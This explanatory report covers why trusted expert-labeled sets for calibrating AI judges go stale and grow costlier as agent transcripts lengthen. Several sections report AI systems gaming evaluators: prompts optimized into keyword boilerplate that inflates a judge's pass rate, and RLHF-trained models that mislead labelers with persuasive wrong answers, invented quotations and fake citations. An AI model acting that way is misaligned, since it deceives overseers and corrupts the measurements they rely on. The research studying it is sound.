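# Rising expert labeling cost as AI outputs grow longer and subtler

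## What is a trusted labeled set, and why must it be renewed?

In expert labeling, qualified people judge whether an AI model's output is right, such as whether a proof holds or a change to a program fixes the fault. Developers need far more of these judgments than experts can supply, so they leave most of the judging to automated checkers. They pay experts to label only a small set of outputs, called a trusted labeled set, and use it to measure how often the checkers are wrong. The set goes out of date when the model changes, and the developer then has to pay for another. Better models tend to produce longer outputs with fewer and subtler errors. Fewer people can judge these outputs, so each new set tends to cost more.

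A policy is the AI model that a developer is training or evaluating. For example, the policy might be a coding agent, a language model that works inside a software project. It receives a bug report, looks through the files, runs commands and returns a patch (a set of changes to the code). A verifier is an automated checker that scores the policy's outputs. It can be a test suite, a grader that applies a rubric (a written list of criteria) or another model. A verifier that is a language model is called a judge. In this example, the judge receives the bug report and the patch and returns "pass" or "fail".

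The judge will fail some working patches and pass some faulty ones, and the developer can't tell how many from its verdicts alone. To find out, the developer needs a trusted set, a small collection of policy outputs that qualified people have labeled. Suppose engineers examine 200 of the agent's patches and find that 100 work and 100 do not. The developer then runs the judge on the same 200. If it passes 95 of the working patches and 20 of the faulty ones, its true acceptance rate is 95% and its false acceptance rate is 20%.

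*PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark on which AI agents try to replicate published AI research, included a trusted set of this kind. Its makers graded partial replications of five papers by hand, using rubrics of pass-or-fail items, and compared several models' verdicts with their own. The most cost-effective judge, o3-mini, reached an F1 score of 0.83 (1 would mean no mistakes) and cost $66 per paper. That model is long out of date, but developers still set up the check in much the same way. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small human-labeled set to estimate the judge's error rates and pairs it with a far larger set that only the judge has labeled. One of its simulations uses 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge.

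### From pass rate to success rate

The judge's pass rate is a mixture of working patches that it rightly passes and faulty patches that slip through:

pass rate = success rate × true acceptance rate + (1 − success rate) × false acceptance rate

Solving for the success rate gives the correction:

corrected success rate = (observed pass rate − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

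Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and added a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of both the labeled set and the test data.

If the judge passes 77% of the agent's patches, the rates above give a corrected success rate of (0.77 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.57 / 0.75, or 76%. The correction is small because the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel, by luck. Out of 100 patches, 76 work and 24 do not, and the judge wrongly fails about four of the working ones and wrongly passes about five of the faulty ones. For a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, Lee and colleagues show that the raw pass rate is too high when the policy's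 true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

The denominator is the margin between the two acceptance rates (0.75 here), which statisticians call Youden's index. If the margin is zero, the judge passes right and wrong outputs equally often, so its verdicts can't help tell them apart, and the formula divides by zero. If the margin is small but positive, the formula gives an answer but magnifies every error in its inputs.

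### Why old labels mislead

Now suppose that the engineers labeled patches from an earlier version of the agent. The judge passed 72.5% of that version's patches, and correcting for the judge's errors gives a success rate of 70%. After more training, the judge passes 77%. The developer applies the old error rates, gets a success rate of 76%, and reports a gain of six points.

But the newer agent's faulty patches may look better than the old ones did. If the judge now passes 40% of them, the correct calculation is (0.77 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.37 / 0.55, or about 67%, which means the agent has become slightly worse.

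| Policy and labels | Pass rate | True acceptance | False acceptance | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, its own labels | 72.5% | 95% | 20% | 70% |
| New version, old labels | 77% | 95% | 20% | 76% |
| New version, new labels | 77% | 95% | 40% | 67% |

The developer could not have detected the problem with the old set. Running the judge on the old patches again gives 20% again, because neither the patches nor the judge has changed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) describes this as a general limit on fixed labeled sets, which can reveal a change in the judge but not a change in the judge's errors that comes from the new version's outputs. An old set therefore still has one good use, comparing a new judge with the previous one. To measure the judge on the current policy, the developer must renew the trusted set, which means replacing all or part of it with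 newly labeled outputs of that policy.

Correcting with stale labels can be worse than not correcting. In the example, the raw pass rate rose by 4.5 points while the true success rate fell by 2.7, so the uncorrected comparison is off by about seven points. Correcting with the stale labels raises the error to almost nine. Li shows that when the old version's success rate is known from its own labels, this error equals the shift in the pass rate caused by the judge's changed behavior, divided by the old margin. Here the judge passes an extra 20% of the faulty patches, which make up about 33% of the total, so the shift is 6.5 points. Dividing that by the old margin of 0.75 gives 8.7. If the old margin had been 0.30, the same shift would have produced an error of about 22 points.

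Li had three fixed judges score patches from 35 publicly released coding agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues in which the project's own tests decide whether a patch works. The judges passed far more faulty patches than the judge in the example, with median false acceptance rates of 40%, 66% and 66%. The rates also varied widely between agents, from 2% to 69% for the strictest judge. On the same tasks, the judges accepted faulty patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half, so the assumed rise from 20% to 40% is reasonable. A follow-up on eight configurations of another agent framework, OpenHands, found the same pattern, but it used the same 250 issues.

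Li then used the judge's error rates on each older version to correct the score of its successor, as a developer with an old trusted set would. Across 20 pairs of versions and three judges, this worsened 59 of the 60 comparisons and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase comes from noise, which any correction would magnify. In simulations where the judges' errors did not depend on the agent, correction still multiplied the error by about 1.7 on average, but never by close to the observed factor of 5.2.

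These numbers probably overstate the danger for a developer with a good judge. The margins in the 20 pairs were small, with medians between 0.19 and 0.38, and a fourth judge with incomplete data, Claude Opus 5.5, did much less badly (3.5 points rising to 5.2). The reference labels also came from tests, which sometimes reject sound patches. When a separate model reviewed a sample of the "faulty" patches that most judges had passed, its verdict matched the judges' on 23% of them, and no human reviewer has yet determined which verdicts are right. Li's second dataset does have expert labels, for 1,106 transcripts (full records of an agent's run) from four web-browsing agents. There the stale correction also raised the average error, but by less, from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

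False acceptance can rise for two reasons as a policy develops. The first is simply that the policy becomes more competent. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models checked one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions with known solutions. When stronger models wrote the answers, the checkers rejected a much smaller share of the wrong ones but accepted only a slightly larger share of the right ones.

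The other reason to renew a trusted set is training against the judge. When a judge's score serves as the reward, the policy changes in whatever way raises the score, whether by improving real quality or by exploiting the judge's blind spots. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the score as true quality plus a bias term plus noise, and calls it reward hacking when optimization increases the bias term instead of quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that an automatic optimizer, rewriting prompts to raise a judge's scores, wrapped every explanation in meaningless boilerplate full of keywords the judge favored. The measured pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. A trusted set from before that change would contain no such boilerplate, so it could not show how the judge treats it.

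Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the share of right outputs changes, say from 50% to 75%, as long as the judge's two acceptance rates stay the same. One trusted set would therefore serve for years if a judge responded only to whether an output was right. Lee and colleagues also note that response length and style may influence a judge. Both change between versions of a policy, so the acceptance rates may change too. Other methods for combining expert and judge labels have the same limitation. For example, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) requires both sets of outputs to come from the same model.

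Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the reuse of labels across two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions. In mathematics, the judges' margins were fairly similar for both models, and the corrections worked tolerably well. In biology, one judge had a margin of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's, and a correction shared between the models could rank the worse model higher with apparent confidence. The developer cannot know beforehand which case applies. As Fiedler points out, checking whether the error rates have stayed the same requires labels for each model's answers, which reuse was meant to avoid collecting. A small set of new labels may be enough to catch a large shift, but the developer will always need some.

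### What a renewal costs

The price of a renewal follows from a simple identity:

cost of a renewal = fixed cost + items × person-hours per item × hourly rate

The fixed cost is what the developer pays to write the instructions, run a pilot and recruit the labelers before the first label counts. Items are the outputs that need labels. Person-hours per item are the total time people spend labeling and reviewing one output, so two people who each spend half an hour on a patch use one person-hour.

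In an easy case, labeling 300 short chat answers at five minutes each and $31 an hour takes 25 hours and costs $775, plus the fixed cost. These figures are illustrative, and the sum is trivial for a company that trains AI models. But the factors multiply, so the same 300 items cost $6,200 if each answer takes ten minutes, two people must read it, and each person charges $62 an hour.

Each term tends to rise. The number of items grows because, as errors get rarer, a developer must label more outputs to find enough wrong ones to measure false acceptance. Person-hours per item grow because long outputs take longer to read, subtle errors take longer to find, and doubtful labels need a second or third opinion. The hourly rate rises as the tasks move beyond what most people can judge. The fixed cost rises because specialists are harder to recruit and difficult judgments need more careful instructions.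 A developer's yearly bill also depends on the renewal interval, the time between renewals, which is shorter when the policy changes quickly.

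## How much more time does a long output or agent transcript take to label?

The 300 short chat answers in the earlier example took 25 person-hours to label. Some agent transcripts have taken roughly two hours each, and at that rate 300 of them would take 600 person-hours.

A transcript is slow to label because the labeler may have to read dozens or hundreds of steps, including the model's reasoning, the commands it ran and their output. Several research teams have reported average times of between 14 minutes and 1.7 hours for one reading of one transcript, and further reviews brought the total to as much as three hours.

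### What the labelers did and how long it took

The two-hour figure comes from *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), in which four labelers with experience in software engineering and debugging marked every error in 148 transcripts. The transcripts came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that an AI assistant has to answer by searching the web and using tools, and from the software benchmark SWE-bench. The labelers went through each transcript span by span (a span is one call to a model or a tool) and recorded each error's location and category, the evidence for it and how much harm it did. They also scored each run as a whole for reliability, security, planning and how well it followed instructions.

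Labeling took 30 minutes on average for a GAIA transcript and 40 for one from SWE-bench. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds of about 20 minutes each, so checking took up most of the total time, which was 110 minutes for GAIA and 120 for SWE-bench.

The labelers did not check anything outside the transcript. If an agent misreported a web page and the transcript did not show the page's text, they could not notice the error. Deshpande and colleagues say that checking such information would take more time. A developer whose policy does web research can't skip these checks, because an answer that relies on a false source is wrong.

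In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) present Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents that pass work to one another. Three experts had to name the agent responsible for each failure and the earliest step that, if done correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. When an agent had used a web browser, the experts visited the same sites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

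The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or 84.3 in total, about 27 minutes per transcript. The total is low partly because they divided the transcripts among themselves. They met to discuss only the labels they were unsure of (15% to 30%, depending on the person), then looked through one another's work. They also had to find only one faulty step per transcript, whereas the TRAIL labelers had to find every error.

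The 27-minute figure also underestimates the time needed to label long runs. Zhang and colleagues tested one of the agent systems, Magentic-One, on only 30 questions from the GAIA benchmark because its logs were too long and complex to annotate more. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which reused the dataset, reports an average of about 9 steps for the 126 runs by automatically generated agent teams and 52 steps for the 58 Magentic-One runs, so the overall average is only about 22 steps.

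*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later used the same two kinds of agent system and the same source benchmarks but asked for much more detailed labels. Three hired experts each labeled all 289 runs independently. For every step, they decided whether it had contributed to the failure and, if it had, wrote down why and what the agent should have done instead. Each expert needed about 31 minutes per run for runs that averaged 33 steps and 14 minutes for runs that averaged 8. The work took 346 person-hours in total, or 72 minutes per run, which is 2.6 times as long as in Who&When. The detail a developer asks for and the number of labelers can affect total labeling time as much as the length of the transcript does.

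Both of these datasets contain only failed runs, so the labelers knew the outcome before they began. For a trusted set, people have to decide whether each run succeeded. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. People recorded themselves doing tasks in desktop programs such as spreadsheets and image editors, and reviewers then decided whether each recording showed the task completed as instructed. The median item has 121 steps, each with a screenshot and an action.

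The company that supplied the workers reported an average of 1.70 hours for the first review of a recording, 0.25 hours for a review of the type of mistake, and 1.20 hours for a second-stage review, which add up to 3.15 person-hours. Workers spent another 4 hours designing and recording each task, but that is not labeling time, since a developer's policy produces its own transcripts. The first review probably included some checks on recording quality, which a developer would not need either. The original estimate for the project, including production, was 1,960 hours, but the final figure was 6,077.5 because calibrating the reviewers led to extra review passes.

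Labeling is faster when a machine has already searched for errors. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), AI judges first flagged suspicious steps in transcripts. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then decided whether the flagged errors were real and whether the judge had explained them correctly. They took about 20 minutes for a customer-service transcript and 30 minutes for one in which the agent wrote data-analysis code. But they did not look for errors the judges had missed, and they never saw a transcript in which no judge had flagged anything. Such labels can't be used to calculate a false acceptance rate, which depends on those missed errors.

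| Source of the timing | The labeler's job | Typical length | One reading | All person-time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues, GAIA | Mark every error | 8 spans | 30 min | 110 min |
| Deshpande and colleagues, SWE-bench | Mark every error | 33 spans | 40 min | 120 min |
| Zhang and colleagues | Find the step that caused the failure | 22 steps | not reported | 27 min |
| In and colleagues, short runs | Judge every step and explain the faults | 8 steps | 14 min | 42 min |
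| In and colleagues, long runs | Judge every step and explain the faults | 33 steps | 31 min | 93 min |
| Lù and colleagues | Decide whether the instruction was fulfilled | 121 steps (median) | 102 min | 189 min |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Check errors that a judge had flagged | not reported | 20 to 30 min | not reported |

### Does the time grow in proportion to length?

Labeling time grew more slowly than transcript length in the data from In and colleagues. The long runs had about four times as many steps as the short ones but took 2.2 times as long to label, so the time per step fell from 1.75 minutes to 0.94. The increase was even smaller in TRAIL, where the SWE-bench transcripts had almost four times as many spans as the GAIA ones but one reading took a third longer.

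One likely reason is that part of the work is the same for every transcript. The labeler has to understand the task and what would count as success before judging any step, however few steps there are. A simple model separates this part from the rest:

minutes per reading = fixed minutes + minutes per step × number of steps

The two averages from In and colleagues give (31 − 14) / (33 − 8) = 0.68 minutes per step and 14 − 8 × 0.68 = 8.6 fixed minutes. Two averages can't test the model, because a straight line fits any two points. The short and long runs also came from different agent systems, so they may differ in more than their number of steps.

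Still, the saving may not last as runs get longer. In the model, the fixed 8.6 minutes make up about 60% of the time for an 8-step run, 28% for a 33-step run and less than 10% for a 120-step run. At that length, doubling the number of steps nearly doubles the time. The model predicts 91 minutes for a 121-step run, and the reviewers in Lù and colleagues took 102 minutes for recordings of about that length. The similarity may be a coincidence, since these reviewers looked at screenshots and gave one verdict on the whole recording, while the experts hired by In and colleagues read logs and judged every step.

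The answer also depends on how one measures length. The same calculation for TRAIL gives only 0.41 minutes per span plus a fixed 27 minutes, but spans vary in how much text they contain. The GAIA transcripts average about 287,000 tokens (the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes), and the SWE-bench ones average 617,000. Measured in tokens, the SWE-bench transcripts are only about twice as long, though that difference is still much larger than the difference in labeling time. Nobody can read 600,000 tokens in 40 minutes, so the labelers must have skipped most of the raw transcript, much of which is repeated context and machine-readable data.

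Labelers can skip less of a video. For *RoboGaze* (2026), they looked for errors in 914 AI-generated clips of robots carrying out instructions. They watched each clip once for the gist and again for possible errors, then replayed each error slowly to mark its start and end to a tenth of a second. One labeling pass took about 24 times the clip's running time. A minute-long clip took five to six times as long as a ten-second one, so labeling time was almost proportional to length. This comparison isolates the effect of length better than the others in the group, because one team did the same job on clips that differed mainly in length.

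When labeling time follows length this closely, a few long items can take up much of the total. In *RoboGaze*, the 14% of clips that ran for more than 40 seconds took nearly half of the labeling time. The median clip took 5 minutes per pass, but the mean was 8. A plan based on the median would have set aside 152 hours for two passes over all 914 clips, but the passes took 245.

Agent runs also vary a lot in length. A tenth of the recordings in Lù and colleagues have more than 186 steps, and the longest has 358, about three times the median. A developer who times a pilot on a handful of typical transcripts will therefore tend to underestimate the cost of a renewal. Dropping the longest transcripts would lower the cost, as it did for Who&When. But the judge may make different mistakes on long runs than on short ones, in which case the trusted set would give the wrong error rates for the policy's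 work as a whole.

### What makes long transcripts slower to judge

Later steps in a transcript may well take longer to judge than earlier ones, although the simple model assumes they don't. Qi and colleagues point out that the evidence for or against a step may be far from it, in the original instructions or in the result of a much earlier command. In one of their examples, a customer asks an airline's agent to move two flights in a reservation and, if a $200 budget allows, to upgrade the cabin and add luggage. The airline's policy requires all flights in one reservation to have the same cabin class. The run lasts 49 steps, and the labelers placed the decisive error at step 25. To see that error, a labeler has to remember the policy, the budget and the changes the agent has already made.

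After finding an error, a labeler also has to follow it through the rest of the run to see whether the agent corrects it and whether it affects later steps. Qi and colleagues had three people mark every local error in 50 failed runs with 1,373 steps in total. They found 381 errors, between seven and eight per run, and longer runs had more of them. Only one error in each run was decisive. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 62%, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% had no effect on later steps.

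In the worst case, this work grows with the square of the length. Suppose that there is one error every 3.6 steps, as in those 50 runs, and that the labeler rereads everything after each error. On average, half the run comes after an error, so the rereading adds up to:

steps reread = (n / 3.6) × (n / 2) = n² / 7.2

This comes to 125 steps of rereading for a 30-step run and 500 for a 60-step run. Real labelers can keep track of several errors in one reading, so they should reread much less, and none of the published times show such steep growth. But those times are averages over groups of fairly short runs, where the effect would be hard to see. Some labelers also had help. Because the transcripts were so long and difficult, Qi and colleagues gave their labelers details of the failed tests and three AI models' suggestions for where the decisive error was.

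Checking things outside the transcript adds time that can't be estimated from the transcript's length. A single step in which an agent reads a long report may take a labeler an hour to verify. Code can also be slow to check, since a labeler who doubts a result may have to rebuild the project and rerun the command. Pisupati and colleagues attribute the ten extra minutes for their coding transcripts to the complexity of judging work with code.

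Checking only the result, without reading the transcript, works well for many coding tasks, because the patch is much shorter than the record of how the agent arrived at it, and tests can help decide whether it is correct. For other tasks, the result hides the mistake. Lù and colleagues describe a 115-step recording in which the user asked for a logo with a triangle in it and the worker drew a pentagon. The later steps, recoloring and exporting the image, went as requested and made the job look complete. In another case the work was fine, but the status update went to a channel that the whole organization could read, which nobody had asked for. A labeler who checked only the finished project would have passed it.

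Lù and colleagues also gave an AI judge only the instruction and the last screenshot. Its accuracy was 49.1%, when guessing would give 50%. The benchmark is designed to exaggerate the problem. Its failures are recordings of an agent succeeding at a slightly different task, so successes and failures both end in a plausible state. Cruder failures, such as a crash or an agent that repeats itself until it runs out of time, are easier to see at the end, but they become less common as agents improve.

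Labelers seem to spend most of their time searching for possible mistakes rather than judging them. Reviewers in the study by Lù and colleagues needed 1.70 hours for a first review but only 15 minutes per recording to check it against the instruction for the other task in its pair. The two instructions differed in one important requirement, so the reviewers knew roughly where to look. They may also have known the recordings by then, which would explain part of the difference. When a developer needs fresh labels for a new policy, the labeler has neither advantage and has to search the whole transcript. A correct run takes the longest because there is no error at which to stop.

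More time also does not guarantee a dependable label. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of labelers who had studied the same failed run chose the same step as its cause only 40% of the time.

### How quickly is the work getting longer?

The best-known measurements of how long a task AI models can complete come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released in August 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which makes little difference to a sixtyfold increase. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every three months from 2024 onward.

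The top of this scale is uncertain because METR has measured human times for few tasks of eight hours or more. In May 2026 it said its current tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours. Still, the trend shows that developers can now give agents work that would take a person many hours, up from minutes three years earlier.

The horizon measures how long a person would need for the task, so a sixtyfold increase doesn't mean that transcripts have become sixty times longer or that labeling takes sixty times as long. An agent might write a short script that does an afternoon's work in one step, or spend 50 steps trying to install a program that a person would have installed in a minute.

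The ratio between the time it takes to label an attempt at a task and the time it takes to do the task also varies. Pisupati and colleagues note that an experienced engineer needs about one hour for a SWE-bench task, while the transcript of an agent's attempt takes about two hours to label. They take the two hours from TRAIL, where the figure includes the four rounds of verification. A single labeler needed 40 minutes, or two-thirds of the time it would take to do the task. By contrast, the first review of the 850 desktop recordings in Lù and colleagues took more than eight times as long as the recordings themselves, which last 166 hours in total, or about 12 minutes each.

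Counting steps gives a more direct, though rough, comparison. The SWE-bench transcripts in TRAIL, from an agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, average 33 spans. Qi and colleagues collected coding transcripts from newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. These average 120 steps, or 3.7 times as many. Part of the increase comes from the harder tasks and different agent software, so the newer models would not necessarily produce longer transcripts on the same tasks. But developers do give better models harder tasks, so labelers still have more to read.

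If reading an older transcript once took 40 minutes, reading a newer one might take between 76 minutes (based on the fixed and per-span times from TRAIL) and 147 minutes (if time grows in proportion to length). For a trusted set of 200 transcripts, each read once by one person, the total would rise from 133 hours to between 253 and 490. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the lengths timed in TRAIL, and they assume that a newer model's step is as easy to judge as an older one's.

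The main weakness of this evidence is that it compares different datasets. The labelers had different jobs, tools and levels of experience, and the researchers counted hours in different ways. Nobody appears to have published times for one team labeling the outputs of successive models on the same tasks, although Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBENCH*, name the cost of new labels as one of the main obstacles to keeping such datasets current. A proper test would give the same people transcripts from an old and a new model in random order, without telling them which was which. Random order matters because labelers get faster with practice, so if they always labeled the newer model last, its transcripts could seem quicker to judge than they are.

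## Why are the errors of stronger models harder for people to see?

A labeler can spend as long on one model's output as on another's and still judge it less accurately. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check each answer from a language model, before and after training the model to win approval. After the training, people worked for about as long but passed many more of the wrong answers, so the labels were less reliable at roughly the same cost.

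People often merge two separate claims about stronger models. One is that they make fewer errors, which would raise the number of items in a renewal. The other is that their errors are harder to find, which would raise the person-hours per item.

The evidence is strong that better models make fewer errors on the same tasks. METR's time horizons, for example, imply that GPT-5 usually completes half-hour tasks that GPT-4 usually failed. But people give better models harder tasks, so errors may not become rarer in the work that labelers see.

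The most systematic evidence that stronger models' errors are harder to detect comes from AI checkers. In mathematics experiments by Zhou and colleagues, one checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model (Llama-3.1-8B) but only 17% of those from a stronger one (Qwen3-32B). The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the rarity of the stronger model's errors can't explain the difference.

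Problem difficulty also doesn't seem to explain why stronger models' errors are harder to see. It mainly affected how many right answers the checkers rejected, with no consistent effect on how many wrong ones they rejected. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that checkers rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of the right answers to the easiest quarter.

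People may not lose accuracy as steeply as these checkers did, and all the models involved are now old. But several of the likely causes would affect people too.

### Obvious errors disappear first

Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves, which gives a checker an easy reason to reject the answer. A stronger model may miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the whole solution reads well. When the researchers had another model look for surface errors such as self-contradictions, it found them in a smaller share of the stronger models' solutions.

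This alone can raise the false acceptance rate, even if no single error becomes harder to see. Suppose a labeler misses 10% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones, and a new model makes far fewer obvious errors but almost as many subtle ones. The figures below are invented, and each row covers 100 outputs.

| Model | Outputs with obvious errors | Outputs with subtle errors | Wrong outputs missed | False acceptance rate |
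|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30 | 10 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 / 40 = 22.5% |
| Newer | 5 | 8 | 0.5 + 4.8 = 5.3 | 5.3 / 13 = 41% |

The labeler's false acceptance rate nearly doubles, to two in five wrong outputs, but the number of wrong outputs accepted falls from about nine per hundred outputs to about five. This change helps a developer who only wants to keep bad outputs away from users, but hurts one who needs accurate labels for the wrong outputs.

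### Training for approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a model (the policy) to produce outputs that people like. People rate or compare outputs, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those preferences, and the policy then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Errors lower the score only if people notice them. If people also tend to approve of confident answers with plausible evidence, the policy can score higher by sounding convincing when it is wrong.

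Wen and colleagues used two tasks to test whether this happens. The first used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had already settled which answers were right. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

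The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to check the answers about passages. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with Python experience, checked the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. A trial round had removed careless labelers from both groups, and both earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had written them before or after RLHF.

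For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B using two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages. The general one was trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B and rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. They meant this to imitate their labelers, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

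| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Labelers' error rate | Labelers' false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true success rates barely changed, so the higher approval came almost entirely from persuasion. With the task-specific reward, labelers were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the increase. Errors became harder to see without becoming rarer, so the experiment separates the two claims.

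The labelers tried at least as hard after the model was trained. On question answering, they used the full three minutes both before and after training. On programming, they took slightly longer after training (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The labelers' comments help explain why the errors were hard to see. Before training, the model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics looked more relevant. Its faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so labelers relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the program from before training failed the labeler's first test, while the program from after training passed every test the labeler wrote. Yet the later program passed only 26.8% of the official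 tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one.

Many labelers had also looked first for lines that would crash on unusual input, such as those that read past the end of a list. The trained model wrote fewer such lines.

As a check, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead of approval and tested them on 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, and the false acceptance rate rose much less. In this experiment, then, the earlier rise in false acceptances came mostly from rewarding approval rather than from training the models to be right.

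### Does the result hold up?

The question-answering results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training runs had cut the passages to a few hundred tokens. For 86% to 88% of the questions, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer them. The reward models' input did not include the passage. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so persuasion was almost the only way to raise the score.

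Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt that made the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they still didn't see it fall as the reward rose. So the missing text can't fully explain the original result, which may depend on the particular model or prompt.

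The original researchers reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

The programming result looks more reliable, although about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

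The critique is about how the model came to write misleading answers. It does not change the fact that people passed more of them, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. The experiment is therefore good evidence that labelers working under a fixed time limit can miss persuasive errors, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such errors, especially in models much larger than those tested.

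According to *Checking the Checkers*, tests on a fixed set of outputs may underestimate how often an automated verifier wrongly accepts outputs when a policy trains against it instead of human approval, although nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

### Fluent detail

Reviewers rarely check every claim with equal care. They use vague passages, missing sources and clumsy explanations as cues for where to look. When a model writes fluently and supplies plausible detail throughout, its errors lack these cues.

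Invented citations are a simple example. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can't tell an answer that looks sourced from one that is sourced unless they check, and that people who compare answers for RLHF usually skip this expensive step. A labeler can see immediately that an answer with no citations lacks support, but has to open all ten citations in another answer to learn the same thing.

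Direct evidence that explanations mislead people is less clear. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates a model's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. The participants were in groups of 25 that saw different kinds of explanation.

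| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and a case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and a case for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The full reasoning made people accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. Each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of four points could easily be due to chance, and even the improvement from seeing both sides is uncertain.

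A comparison within the group that saw the full reasoning provides better evidence. When people found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the accepted answers were wrong. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged more accurately overall. Whether people found the reasoning helpful was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

These participants could rarely solve the problems themselves. Experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, so fluent detail should mislead them less. That advantage shrinks when the output covers work that would take even an expert hours to reproduce.

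### A right answer can hide a wrong step

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Models can also reach correct answers through invalid reasoning, and training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to discourage it. Palod and colleagues cite several studies that found only a loose connection between whether a model's written reasoning is correct and whether its answer is correct.

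Whether a faulty derivation matters depends on what the developer wants to measure. It may be harmless if users need only a number, but one invalid step can ruin a proof even if the theorem is true. Agents can also fail silently, as in some *MAADBENCH* runs.

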